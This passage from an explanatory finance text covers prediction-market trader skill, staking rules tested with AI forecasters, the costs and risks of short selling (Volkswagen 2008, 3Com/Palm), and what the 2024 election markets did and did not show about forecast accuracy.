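Gómez-Cram and colleagues tried to identify skill directly in *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), which covers 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. They kept each account's events, prices, stakes and timing the same but randomly reversed whether it bought or sold, then compared its actual profit with the results of 10,000 such simulations. They reversed all trades on the same event together, because someone who buys Trump and sells Harris has in effect made one bet.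 Nechepurenko (2026) describes and criticises this method in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*.

Suppose Alice makes $100 on each of nine events and loses $100 on a tenth, for a profit of $800. If a coin flip decided whether to reverse her position on each event, she would make at least $800 only 1.1% of the time, so she counts as skilled. Bob also makes $800, but he makes $1,250 on one event and loses $50 on each of nine others. Random reversals would do at least as well half the time, because only the direction of his one big bet matters, so he counts as lucky.

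With a cutoff of 5%, the accounts divide up as follows.

| Group | Share of accounts | Share of total gains |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners and market makers | 3.2% | more than 30% |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% | about 69% |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% | none |
| Unskilled losers | 6.4% | none |

Most of the gains therefore went to accounts whose success could have been luck, or skill that the test can't detect. A single win would happen at random half the time, and four wins out of four would happen one time in 16, so an account needs bets on at least five events to pass.

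The test may miss people with inside information, who might need only one bet. Shortly before US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, three accounts bet heavily on his removal. The test classed all three as lucky. US prosecutors later charged an Army sergeant with using classified information about the operation to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. According to Nechepurenko, the alleged profit matches that of one of the three accounts to the dollar.

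Gómez-Cram and colleagues therefore used a separate rule to look for insiders. It flags accounts that opened within a week before an event, made at least $1,000 on it, and never traded on anything else. It flagged 1,950 accounts, but Nechepurenko points out that the rule also catches curious newcomers who placed one lucky bet and left. Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts and concluded that insider trading was unlikely to explain the largest winners' results.

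The test may also wrongly count people who buy near-certainties as skilled. Suppose someone with no special knowledge buys ten unrelated contracts at 90 cents, and each event has a 90% chance of happening. The expected profit is zero, but there is a 35% chance that all ten events happen. In that case, reversing any of the trades would have turned a gain into a loss, so the account would easily count as skilled. If the test works as Nechepurenko describes, some of the 3% could be accounts like this.

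### Is it information or execution?

Della Vedova concludes that the winners profit from execution, meaning they trade at better prices. Gómez-Cram and colleagues think the profit comes mainly from information. They find that skilled accounts' trades predict both the next price change and the final outcome. According to The Jerusalem Post, they also find that these accounts tend to react first to news.

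The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. When Alice buys at 50 cents and Bob buys at 85, Della Vedova attributes the 35-cent difference to execution. But if 50 cents is the right price when Alice buys, she only breaks even on average, even though she bought early. To make money, she has to find contracts that are too cheap, perhaps because she knows something, or people who will sell to her for less than a contract is worth. The trading record isn't enough to tell which she did.

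Random reversal can't separate forecasting skill from market-making profit either. Suppose a contract is worth 60 cents and a market maker buys it at 59. Selling at 59 would have lost a cent, so the purchase looks like a good choice of direction even if the maker knew nothing about the event. Gómez-Cram and colleagues put the obvious market makers in a separate category, but many other traders use limit orders and can profit the same way.

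In the five-minute bitcoin bets covered by *Who Aggregates Information?*, persistent makers earned 91.4% of their profit at settlement and less than 9% from buying and selling before it. Profit at settlement is not necessarily a sign of good prediction, because a maker who buys a contract worth 60 cents for 59 and holds it also receives the extra cent, on average, at settlement.

In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) examined 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that traders buy "yes" too often in markets that mostly settle "no". Makers' gains from this habit offset their losses to better-informed traders. A maker who knows about the habit can profit from it without researching any particular event.

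*Whether Is Not When* (2026) is the most direct attempt to separate kinds of forecasting knowledge. It studies sets of Polymarket contracts on whether something will happen by various dates, and divides the profit from 9.3 million trades into a part from predicting whether events happen and a part from predicting when. Almost no accounts showed skill at predicting whether events happen, while an estimated 1.4% to 3.8% showed skill at predicting when. Among accounts with at least ten sets of contracts, those with significant profits from timing made 62% of their trades by volume by posting an order and waiting for someone to accept their price, compared with 36% for the others.

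Poor prices probably explain much of the average retail trader's loss, while information probably helps explain the success of a small group. Della Vedova's averages don't rule out such a group, because a few well-informed accounts would barely change the accuracy of a category with many thousands of members.

### Does success last?

Akey and colleagues find that traders who do well in one month do only modestly better than others in the next. They add that this advantage may come from sample selection instead of skill. For example, if traders who lose money tend to quit, past winners will be overrepresented in the remaining accounts.

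Gómez-Cram and colleagues got a more impressive result when they classified accounts on some events and tested them on others. Of the skilled accounts, 44% passed again, compared with roughly 10% of skilled managers in studies of mutual funds. However, they chose the second set of events at random from the same period as the first, so the result shows that these accounts did well across different events, but not that they continued to do well later. Buyers of near-certainties who passed once would also often pass again. In the example with ten contracts at 90 cents, they would have a 35% chance of passing each time.

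*Whether Is Not When* has a stricter test, because it selects accounts by their results on earlier contracts and checks them on later ones. Of the accounts with significant timing profits in the first half, 22.5% had them again in the second half, compared with 9% of other accounts. This suggests some lasting skill, although most of the selected accounts didn't repeat their success.

Even when success lasts, it may be hard to copy. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) tested copying successful accounts, first with simulated orders and then with real ones, and found that past profits didn't reliably lead to a lasting advantage or to profitable copying. Someone who copies a trade has to wait for it to appear, and by then the price may have moved. If it has risen, the copier, like Bob, pays more for the same contract.

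### When does better accuracy become profit?

Trading records don't include traders' forecasts. A trader who buys at 85 cents might think the event has an 86% or a 99% chance of happening. Gu and colleagues start with the forecast instead, and ask when a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can expect to make money.

In one of their examples, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 50 cents. A forecaster gives the event a 90% chance, and the true probability is 60%. The forecaster is off by 30 percentage points and the market by only 10, but the forecaster still makes 10 cents per contract on average by paying 50 cents for a contract worth 60. A forecaster can expect to profit from a single trade if the forecast and the true probability are both above the price or both below it.

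This profit depends on small stakes. A Kelly bettor with that forecast would stake 80% of her wealth on each bet. A win would multiply her wealth by 1.8 and a loss would multiply it by 0.2, so over many such bets it would typically shrink by about 25% per bet. Market selection theory predicts this because her forecast is less accurate than the price.

A forecaster who is closer to the truth than the price is always on the right side of the price when trading a single binary contract, but another of Gu and colleagues' examples shows that this isn't guaranteed with three outcomes.

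| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| Price | 10 cents | 89 cents | 1 cent |
| True probability | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| Average profit from buying | −5 cents | −79 cents | +84 cents |

The forecaster and the market are both badly wrong about C, but the market is much more wrong than the forecaster about B. The forecaster's squared errors add up to 1.12 and the market's to 1.33, so the forecaster is more accurate. If she bets only on the outcome where she disagrees with the price most, she buys A and loses 5 cents on average. She should have sold B, where the disagreement was almost as large.

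Gu and colleagues' solution is to bet on every outcome in proportion to the disagreement. In the version based on the Brier score, the forecaster buys

2(p − q)

contracts on each outcome, and sells if the number is negative. In the example, she buys 1.02 contracts on A and sells 1.00 on B and 0.02 on C. She loses about 7 cents on A and C together and makes 79 on B, for an average profit of 72 cents.

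To see why this works, write π for the true probability. The average profit on each contract is 2(p − q)(π − q), which equals

(q − π)² − (p − π)² + (p − q)².

The first two terms are the market's squared error minus the forecaster's. Their sum over all outcomes is positive if the forecaster is more accurate than the market. The last term is the squared disagreement, which is never negative. A more accurate forecaster therefore has a positive expected profit, as long as large orders don't move the price too much. A less accurate one can also profit if the disagreement is large enough, as in the example with the 90% forecast.

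The same rule applies across separate events. Suppose five contracts each cost 50 cents. A forecaster correctly gives the first event an 80% chance, but gives each of the other four 49% when the true chance is 60%. She is more accurate than the market overall, because she is far better on the first event and only slightly worse on the rest. But if she trades one contract on each event, on average she makes 30 cents on the first and loses 10 cents on each of the others, losing 10 cents in total. Under the rule, she trades 0.6 contracts on the first and 0.02 on each of the others, and makes about 17 cents in total on average.

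Other ways of scoring forecasts have their own versions of the rule. Gu and colleagues prove that, for any such score, a staking strategy that differs substantially from its version of the rule will cause some more accurate forecasters to lose money on average.

### Tests with AI forecasters

Gu and colleagues tested the rule on 94,453 forecasts that 18 AI models made about events on Kalshi and Polymarket. On an earlier leaderboard, every AI trading agent had lost money, even though several had forecast more accurately than the market. The new test used recorded buying and selling prices but assumed that the bets wouldn't move them. The table shows the results for five of the better forecasters as a percentage of the money spent. The letters stand for different prompts.

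| Model | Part due to accuracy | Part due to disagreement | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3% |

Both versions of GPT-5.5 were less accurate than the market and still made money, though the last result could easily be chance. For the top three models, the rule did clearly better than betting only on the largest disagreements or giving those disagreements less weight. Full Kelly betting with Gemini's forecasts effectively lost the whole budget, returning 139 percentage points less than the rule. But most of the 18 models lost money, so a good staking rule can't make up for sufficiently poor forecasts.

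Gu and colleagues also ran a small trial with real money. In April and May 2026, an agent using Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi for 26 days and turned $200 into $360.67 after $26.31 in fees. It adjusted its positions every two hours as prices and forecasts changed. Only 50.9% of its trades made money, close to the accuracy of Della Vedova's bots. The return was 80%, but it falls to 24% without the three best and three worst trades, which means a few bets produced much of the profit.

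Nicole Kagan, one of the paper's co-authors, works for the research arm of Kalshi, an exchange that has an interest in people believing that good forecasters can make money there. Kagan and her co-authors say that the trial was too small to establish a reliable trading advantage. It does show that the rule can still be profitable after real fees and spreads, at least for an account with a few hundred dollars.

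## Why is it harder to bet against an asset than on it?

The agent that Gu and colleagues ran on Kalshi could bet against an event as easily as on it, because it only had to buy a "no" contract. Betting against most assets is harder. Someone who thinks a share is too cheap can buy it and wait for years, but someone who thinks it is too expensive has to borrow it and sell it, and can lose money even if the price ends up where they expected.

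### Being right and losing anyway

Bob, who sold a borrowed share at $100, has several problems that Alice, who bought a share, doesn't. First, he had to find a lender. This is hardest when other traders have already borrowed most of the supply, which often happens with the shares that people most want to bet against.

The lender charges a fee, usually a yearly percentage of the share's current price. If the fee is 20% and the share stays near $100 for two years, Bob pays about $40, so a fall to $60 at that point would only just cover his fees. Lenders may also face little competition. *Short-Selling Profitability, Market Power, and Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Da, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the two largest lenders control between 50% and 85% of the shares available to borrow.

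The lender can also usually recall the share, for example because she wants to sell it. Bob then has to borrow another one or buy one at that day's price.

Bob's position also grows as it loses money. If Alice's share falls to $50, she has half as much at stake as when she started. If the share rises to $200, Bob's short position is twice as large, and he has less money left to support it.

Suppose Bob correctly thinks the share is worth $60. His account holds the $100 from the sale and $50 of his own, and his broker requires it to hold at least 130% of the share's current price. The $150 is enough until the price passes about $115. At $120 the account must hold $156, so the broker asks Bob for another $6. If he doesn't have it, the broker buys a share for $120 to return to the lender, and Bob loses $20 of his $50. The share then falls to $60, a price at which he would have made $40 if he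 had still held his position.

He could have kept cash in reserve, but he can't know how much he will need. If the price peaks at $140, he has to add $32, and if it peaks at $200, he has to add $110. So a careful short seller bets less than his belief alone would justify. Alice doesn't have this problem unless she borrowed money to buy. If she thinks the share is worth $140 and it first falls to $60, she can wait.

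### The Volkswagen squeeze

By October 2008, many investors had sold Volkswagen's ordinary shares short. The shares looked expensive next to those of competing carmakers, and analysts' consensus was that the price would fall to €140 or less, according to a summary by Tengulov (2021). Tengulov co-wrote the main study of the episode, *Market Efficiency and Limits to Arbitrage* (Allen, Haas and colleagues, 2020), which uses evidence from German court cases to reconstruct what happened.

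Porsche had been building up a stake in Volkswagen, partly by buying options that paid out in cash. The bank that sold it the options protected itself through other banks, which held the shares. Each bank held less than 5%, the level at which it would have had to disclose its holding, so outsiders couldn't see how few shares were left to buy.

On October 26, 2008, Porsche announced that it held 42.6% of Volkswagen's ordinary shares and options on another 31.5%. The state of Lower Saxony held about 20.3%. That left at most 5.6% on the market, while short sellers had borrowed and sold about 13%. As a group, they needed to buy back more than twice as many shares as were available.

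| Date in 2008 | Price of a Volkswagen ordinary share |
|---|---|
| October 17 | roughly €360 |
| October 24 (Friday before the announcement) | about €210 |
| October 27, close | €471 |
| October 28, peak | more than €1,005 |
| October 31, close | €475 |
| December 30 | €250 |

Someone who sold short on October 17 and held until December 30 would have made about €110 a share before fees. But on October 28 that person would have been down about €645 a share, and a broker would have demanded far more money than most short sellers had set aside. People who sold at €210 were still down €40 a share at the end of December, although the price continued to fall in 2009.

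Allen and colleagues estimate that the short sellers lost more than €20 billion and that Porsche made at least €6 billion. The squeeze eased after October 29, when Porsche said it would close out options on up to 5% of the shares, which made more shares available.

Porsche said its announcement would let short sellers settle their positions "without rush and without facing major risks". Allen and colleagues argue that it was a manipulation to save Porsche from insolvency. Porsche had sold put options covering more than half of Volkswagen's ordinary shares, so it owed more as the price fell. In the week before the announcement, its options had lost about €15.7 billion in value. German prosecutors brought a market manipulation case but did not win a conviction.

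### When only the optimists can trade

If pessimists find short selling too expensive or risky, buyers may pay more for a share. The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that the share's price then reflects only the views of its most optimistic potential buyers, as *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (Bart and Masse, 1981) explains.

Suppose a company has issued 15 shares, and 100 investors can each afford one. Twenty of them think a share is worth $140, sixty think it is worth $100 and twenty think it is worth $60. The average estimate is $100, but the 20 optimists compete for 15 shares and bid the price up to $140. The other 80 think this is far too much, but they can only decline to buy.

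Now suppose each investor can sell one share short at no cost. At any price above $100, 80 people want to sell and only 20 want to buy, so the price falls to $100. The 20 pessimists sell short at that price. Their borrowed shares and the company's 15 go to the 20 optimists and to 15 of the people in the middle.

Without short selling, more disagreement raises the price. If the optimists thought the share was worth $160 and the pessimists thought it was worth $40, the average opinion would still be $100, but the price would be $160.

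If the optimists know that pessimists can't sell, they should suspect that they are paying too much and lower their bids. This is the same reasoning that stops the bet in Milgrom and Stokey's example. Miller's argument holds only if at least some optimists don't lower their bids in this way.

The evidence is mixed. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* (2006) found that shares were overpriced when investors disagreed and short selling was difficult, but not when only one of these was true. In *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* (2006), Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis found higher returns for stocks that investors disagreed about more, the opposite of what Miller predicted. They measured disagreement differently because they think the usual measure, the spread of analysts' forecasts, also picks up uncertainty that all the analysts share. Daniel and colleagues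 followed hard-to-borrow stocks for five years and found that the ones that had recently risen did very badly, which fits Miller's argument better.

### Paying more than anyone thinks it is worth

In Miller's example, the buyers believe that the share is worth its price. Harrison and Kreps (1978) showed in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* that the price can be higher than anyone's estimate of what the share will pay its owner. A buyer may pay the higher price because they can later resell the share to someone who has become more optimistic.

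In their example, a share pays a dividend of either $1 or nothing each year. Two groups of investors have the same information but interpret it differently. Contrarians think a dividend is more likely after a year without one, while trend followers think it is more likely after a year with one. Both groups value a dollar next year at 75 cents today, and nobody can sell short.

| | After a year with no dividend | After a year with a dividend |
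|---|---|---|
| Contrarians' chance of a dividend next year | 50% | 33% |
| Trend followers' chance of a dividend next year | 33% | 75% |
| Contrarians' value if they had to hold forever | $1.33 | $1.22 |
| Trend followers' value if they had to hold forever | $1.45 | $1.91 |
| Market price | $1.85 | $2.08 |
| Who owns the share | Contrarians | Trend followers |

After a year with no dividend, the contrarians pay $1.85 for a share whose dividends they value at only $1.33. They see a 50% chance of receiving $1 next year and then selling the share to the excited trend followers for $2.08. Otherwise they will still have a share worth $1.85. The average of $3.08 and $1.85 is $2.46, and 75% of that is $1.85, so the price is fair by their calculation.

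The trend followers also pay more because they can resell. They pay $2.08 because they can sell to the contrarians for $1.85 after a bad year, when they would value the share's dividends at only $1.45. If nobody could resell, the price would never be above $1.91.

The example assumes that each group could afford to buy every share, that everyone knows what the price would be in each situation, and that short selling is banned. *Supply and Shorting in Speculative Markets* (Nutz and Scheinkman, 2017) allows short sales at a cost, which gives the short seller an option that matches the buyer's option to resell. He can hope to buy the share back later from people who have become too gloomy, so he is willing to sell it for less today. If selling short is almost as cheap as buying, the price can be lower than it would be if nobody could resell.

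In Nutz and Scheinkman's model, an unexpected fall in the cost of short selling can make a bubble collapse. They point out that new contracts in 2005 and 2006 made it easier to bet against American mortgage securities, whose prices collapsed in 2007. That timing fits the model, though many other things changed in the housing market during those years.

### 3Com and Palm

Disagreement about a company's prospects can't explain the price of Palm, a maker of handheld computers, in March 2000. Its parent company, 3Com, sold about 5% of Palm to the public and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06, so the Palm shares due on each 3Com share were worth about $145. But a 3Com share cost only $81.81. The two prices implied that the rest of 3Com was worth about minus $63 a share,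 or minus $22 billion in total, even though 3Com had about $10 a share in cash.

Even someone who thought Palm was worth $200 a share should have bought 3Com instead, because it was a cheaper way to get the same Palm shares. A trader with no opinion about either company could have bought one 3Com share, sold 1.525 Palm shares short, and kept the $63 difference. When 3Com handed over its Palm shares, the trader could have returned them to the lender and still owned the 3Com share.

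Palm shares were hard to borrow because only about one in twenty was on the market. Lamont and Thaler (2003) studied this and similar cases in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* and concluded that the mispricing lasted because the subsidiaries' overpriced shares were expensive or impossible to sell short.

*Asset pricing with costly short sales* (Hugonnier, Prieto and Evgeniou, 2022) offers an explanation that relies less on investor error. Someone who owns a share that others want to short can charge them a fee to borrow it, so the share's price should include the fees its owner expects to collect. Palm shares on the market could earn these fees, but those still held by 3Com could not. This could justify part of the gap for owners who lent out their shares, but not for anyone who paid $95 for a share and didn't lend it.

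### When the clients leave

Professional investors may be no better able than Bob to hold on to a position, because most of them trade with other people's money. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, argue that relying on other people's money can make these investors least effective when prices are furthest from what assets are worth.

Suppose clients give a fund $10 million, and its manager shorts $5 million of a stock at $100 a share because she thinks it is worth $60. If the price rises to $150, the fund has lost $2.5 million, a quarter of its clients' money. Her bet is now more attractive, since a fall to $60 would make $4.5 million from this point instead of the original $2 million. But the clients can't easily tell whether the stock has become more overpriced or the manager was wrong about it, and they can sensibly take the loss as some evidence that she was wrong.

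Her short position has grown to $7.5 million, which equals everything the clients have left. If they withdraw half of it, she probably has to buy back about half the shares, which pushes the price up further. Other funds with the same position then lose money too, and their clients may leave for the same reason.

### Are short sellers usually right?

These costs probably deter people from selling short without a strong reason, so short sales may be more informative than most trades. Stocks with high short interest do tend to have low returns afterwards.

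*What Do Short Sellers Know?* (Boehmer, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examined short sales of an average of 1,265 companies a day on the New York Stock Exchange, mainly between 2000 and 2005. Heavily shorted stocks did worse than others, and more than 24% of the difference came on the 12% of days when a company announced its earnings or analysts changed their forecasts or recommendations. Short sellers seem to have anticipated some of this news. The prices also didn't recover over the next 60 days, though they probably would have if the short sales had only pushed them down temporarily.

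But the fees for borrowing a stock can wipe out the profit from correctly predicting its fall. Hugonnier and colleagues sorted stocks into ten groups by the cost of selling them short. Buying the group that was cheapest to short and shorting the most expensive group earned 0.56 to 0.64 percentage points a month more than standard models of risk could explain. This extra return disappeared after they adjusted for lending fees.

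Da and colleagues studied 151 patterns in stock returns that standard models don't explain, each of which suggests buying some stocks and selling others short. Fees reduced the average profit by about 53%. They report that an earlier study by Muravyev, Pearson and Pollet found no statistically significant profit left after fees. In Da and colleagues' data, some profit remained among stocks where rising short interest had been a good predictor of price falls. When lenders of those stocks had little market power, fees took only about 26% of the profit.

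So high short interest is a reason to avoid buying a share, but it may not be a reason to sell the share short, because even if the price falls, the short seller may have to pay much of the profit to the share's lender in fees.

Gargano, Sotes-Paladino and Verwijmeren (2025), in *Short of Capital*, separated short sellers who were losing money from those who were gaining, using data on about 4,000 US stocks from 2011 to 2017. As the example with Bob would suggest, losses led to less short selling afterwards, especially when the losses were large and margin requirements were high, while gains had no such effect. But prices did not become less accurate when the losing short sellers cut back, and short interest predicted returns just as well. The positions already gaining were the ones that strongly predicted further falls.

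Gargano and colleagues infer that most short sellers who are losing money don't know much. If so, margin calls usually force out short sellers whose departure does little harm, and the manager in the Shleifer and Vishny example is less typical than the example suggests. Her clients may even be right to withdraw their money. But this finding is an average over thousands of stocks in years without a crisis like that of 2008, so it doesn't rule out another case like Volkswagen's.

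### Waiting for a distant settlement

Prediction markets avoid most of these problems, since buyers of "no" never face a recall or a margin call. But as with the bets on the Second Coming, both sides have to wait for their money, sometimes for years.

A trader who pays 50 cents for a contract she thinks is worth 60 expects to make the same 10 cents whether it settles tomorrow or in five years (Maresca, 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*). Over five years, a bond that pays 4% a year would earn her more with less risk.

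The economist Werner Antweiler showed in 2012 that this burden is usually unequal between the two sides. At a price of 20 cents, a buyer of "yes" ties up 20 cents and a buyer of "no" ties up 80. The table shows what each must believe to beat a safe investment paying 4% a year, ignoring fees.

| Time until settlement | Buy "yes" at 20 cents if the chance is above | Buy "no" at 80 cents if the chance is below |
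|---|---|---|
| A few days | 20% | 20% |
| Two years | 21.6% | 13.5% |
| Five years | 24.3% | 2.7% |

With five years to wait, someone who thinks the event has only a 5% chance has no reason to bet against it at 20 cents, so the price can stay too high, much as in Miller's argument. Above 50 cents, the price can instead stay too low, because a "yes" bet then ties up more money than a "no" bet. Prices of distant contracts should therefore be too close to 50 cents, rather than always too high.

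Records from Intrade, an earlier prediction market, fit this prediction. According to Maresca, a 2013 study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen of more than 500,000 trades found that prices were fairly well calibrated close to settlement. Further from settlement, contracts on likely events were too cheap and contracts on unlikely events were too expensive.

Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on open positions, as Kalshi began doing in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. If the exchange pays the same 4% as the safe investment and the contract's price doesn't change much, both thresholds in the table return to about 20%. But the interest depends on the position's current value. If a trader pays $500 for 1,000 contracts and the price halves, she then earns interest on only $250, even if she turns out to be right. The rate may also be too low to attract people who would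 otherwise buy shares.

Few long-dated contracts have settled since the exchanges began paying interest, so Maresca tested the idea in simulated markets with large language models as traders. Without interest, the traders put 74.9% of their wealth into contracts that settled in four days but only 16.9% into those that settled in two years. Paying interest raised the two-year share to 61.6% and removed about 83% of the accuracy loss caused by the longer wait.

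The wait itself biased prices by only about 0.7 percentage points, compared with the 6 points that Antweiler's model predicts and the 5 to 11 points that Page and Clemen found. The earlier estimates may have been too high, because real contracts with distant settlement dates also involve events that people know less about. Maresca removed that difference by giving the simulated traders the same information in both cases. But other experiments have found that language models trade more like textbook investors than people do, so the effect on human traders could be larger or smaller.

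## What does the price show about who is right?

If Alice buys a share at $100 and it rises to $130, she has made money, but Bob, who thought it was worth $60, may still be right about the company. A share never settles according to the answer to a stated question, so a rise may show only that other people became more hopeful. It may also happen because short sellers have to buy shares back, as when Volkswagen's shares soared in October 2008.

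When a binary contract settles, everyone can see whether the event happened, but that one result is weak evidence about whose probability was better.

### Why a share's price can't settle an argument

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper contest. Readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose picks came closest to the average choice. A sensible reader would ignore her own taste and guess what the others would pick, knowing they were doing the same.

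An investor can profit by correctly predicting what other people will pay for a share, even if she is wrong about what it is worth. If she thinks a share is worth $100 but expects other people to pay $130 for it next month, she can buy it at $120 and sell it to them. Her profit shows that she understood the other buyers, but she may have been wrong about the company. The contrarians in Harrison and Kreps's example bought shares to resell them at a higher price in this way. A trader who sells a binary contract before settlement can also profit from other people's opinions, but if she holds it until settlement, her payout depends only on the outcome.

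To judge share prices by what the shares earn over many years, economists first have to assume what return investors should require. Eugene Fama called this the joint-hypothesis problem, because any test of whether prices are right is also a test of that assumption.

The share in the earlier example costs $100 and will be worth $110 on average in a year. If 10% is a fair return for the risk, the price is right. If 6% would be enough, the share should cost about $103.80, so it is a bargain at $100. Alice earns 10% on average in both cases, so we can't tell from her profits whether she found a bargain or was only paid for taking a risk.

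Returns also vary so much that the average is hard to measure. If annual returns have a standard deviation of 20%, it would take about 400 years of data to tell an average return of 10% from one of 8% with 95% confidence.

These problems are much smaller for a binary contract that settles within days. The reward for risk and waiting is usually tiny, so researchers can compare prices directly with what happened.

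### The weight of one result

Suppose Alice gives an event a 60% chance, Bob gives it 50%, and it happens. Her probability for this result was 1.2 times his, so an onlooker who thought them equally likely to be right should now favour her by 1.2 to 1, or about 55% to 45%. If the event hadn't happened, the onlooker should have favoured Bob by 1.25 to 1.

Even if Alice had been certain, a "yes" would have favoured her by only 2 to 1. One result is strong evidence only against someone who had almost ruled that result out. If Bob had given the event a 1% chance, the "yes" would favour Alice's 60% by 60 to 1.

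Telling two close forecasts apart takes many results, as with Ana and Ben's bets. If Alice is right, the evidence will favour her by 20 to 1 after about 149 independent events on average.

### The 2024 presidential election

In the autumn of 2024, prediction markets gave Donald Trump a chance of winning 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the leading poll-based models did. Critics thought the markets were biased because their traders didn't resemble voters.

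Over the last month of the campaign, Trump's price on Kalshi averaged about 57 cents, while the models gave him about a 50% chance. He won, but that result alone favours the market over the models by only about 1.1 to 1.

To get more evidence, Crane and Strumpf scored the forecasts every day from October 7 to November 5 and included other contests. Kalshi, which supplied the trading data, benefits if people think its prices are accurate, but it had no control over the election results or the rival forecasts. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

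| Forecaster | National race | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | – |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| The Economist (model) | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight (model) | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

The national scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Because Trump won, whoever gave him the higher chance got the better score. A constant forecast of 57% scores 0.185 and one of 50% scores 0.25. If he had lost, the 57% forecast would have scored 0.325, and the models would have scored better. Scoring the forecasts on 30 days doesn't help much, since all 30 scores depend on the same result.

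The seven battleground states aren't seven separate tests either, because when polls underestimate a candidate in one state, they tend to do so in the others. Trump won all seven, so a forecaster who was more favourable to him did better almost everywhere. The markets and FiveThirtyEight were almost tied on the Senate races, which are a fairer test because their results were more mixed. Democrats won in Michigan and Wisconsin, for example, although Trump carried both states.

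In the House of Representatives races, FiveThirtyEight clearly beat Kalshi, which had the better score in only four of the 24 districts. Kalshi opened these contracts six days before the election, and people traded only $236,000 in them, compared with $10.1 million in the Senate contracts. With so little money at stake, traders may not have bothered to correct the prices. But Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that the sample is too small to rule out bad luck.

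### Could someone have profited by believing the models?

Crane and Strumpf also imagined a trader who believes one of the models and buys one contract a day on Kalshi. If the model gives Trump a higher chance than the price implies, she buys a Trump contract, and otherwise she buys a Harris contract. In the national race, she would have lost 92 cents per dollar if she believed Silver Bulletin or FiveThirtyEight, and the whole dollar if she believed The Economist. In the Senate races, she would have lost 7 cents per dollar with The Economist and made 5 cents with FiveThirtyEight. In the House districts, she would have made 58 cents per dollar with FiveThirtyEight. These figures leave out fees.

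The large national losses follow almost automatically from Trump's win. Whenever a model's probability of a Trump win was below the market price, the trader bought Harris and lost the whole stake. If Harris had won, the trader who believed The Economist's forecast would have made about $1.33 per dollar staked.

Kalshi's prices fail this test when the trades are made on Polymarket. Kalshi's price for Trump averaged only 2.4 cents less than Polymarket's, but someone who used Kalshi's prices as a forecast and traded on Polymarket would also have lost 92 cents per dollar in the national race. So the test shows which side of the market price a forecast was on, but hardly anything about how far it was from that price.

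Betfair, a betting exchange, and British bookmakers also gave Trump a better chance than the models did. This agreement adds little evidence, because traders can see prices elsewhere and profit from any differences. Crane and Strumpf accept that these aren't independent forecasts.

The election is therefore modest evidence in favour of the markets. It doesn't show that 57% was a better estimate than 50%, since a candidate with an even chance wins half the time. Similarly, Trump's win in 2016 didn't prove the market wrong, although he was trading at 22 cents on the exchange PredictIt the day before.

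### Did the traders' politics move the price?

The evidence is stronger on the critics' reason for distrusting the price, because it comes from the behaviour of more than 190,000 traders. The critics were right that Kalshi's traders were unrepresentative, since 86% were men and half were under 30. But most of the money came from Democratic areas. The traders' home zip codes, weighted by the amount traded, had voted only 28% Republican. If people had bought the candidate their neighbours preferred, the price would have leaned towards Harris.

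The large number of male traders also did not push the price towards Trump in the way the critics expected. Among people who made ten or fewer trades, men put a smaller share of their money on Republicans than women did.

Returns rose with the number of trades.

| Trades made | Share of traders | Share of money traded | Return on money traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
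| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

People who traded once did worse than the others, but Crane and Strumpf attribute about half of the gap to the side they took. One-time traders had mostly bought Harris and would have done much better if she had won. The gap therefore does not by itself show that the market gave most weight to its best forecasters.

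Local politics predicted how casual traders bet. In areas where the Republican vote share was 10 percentage points higher, they put about 5 points more of their money on Republican positions. Among people with more than 100 trades, the difference was only 0.8 points and could easily be due to chance.

About four-fifths of the money in this active group came from traders who held both sides, meaning at least 10% of their money was on their smaller side. Many were probably making markets, in which case we can infer little about their opinions from their positions. Among the active traders who bet mainly on one side, a partisan gap of about 5 points remained.

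The traders who held both sides paid 51.4 cents on average for contracts that paid out 50.7% of the time. Crane and Strumpf take this as a sign that the prices were fair. However, anyone who buys both sides equally gets much the same result at any price. Someone who buys Trump at 57 cents and Harris at 43 pays 50 cents on average and wins exactly one of the two bets, as would someone who buys at 80 and 20 cents. The active traders who bet mainly on one side paid 51 cents on average and won 59.6% of the time, but one election isn't enough to tell whether they were skilled or lucky.

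So the critics probably had the wrong reason for doubting the price. The price could still have been wrong for another reason, and only a longer record can show how often that happens.

### How often do events priced at 70 cents happen?

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compares prices with results for 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. It summarises calibration with a curve that turns a price q into a probability:

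q^b / (q^b + (1 − q)^b).

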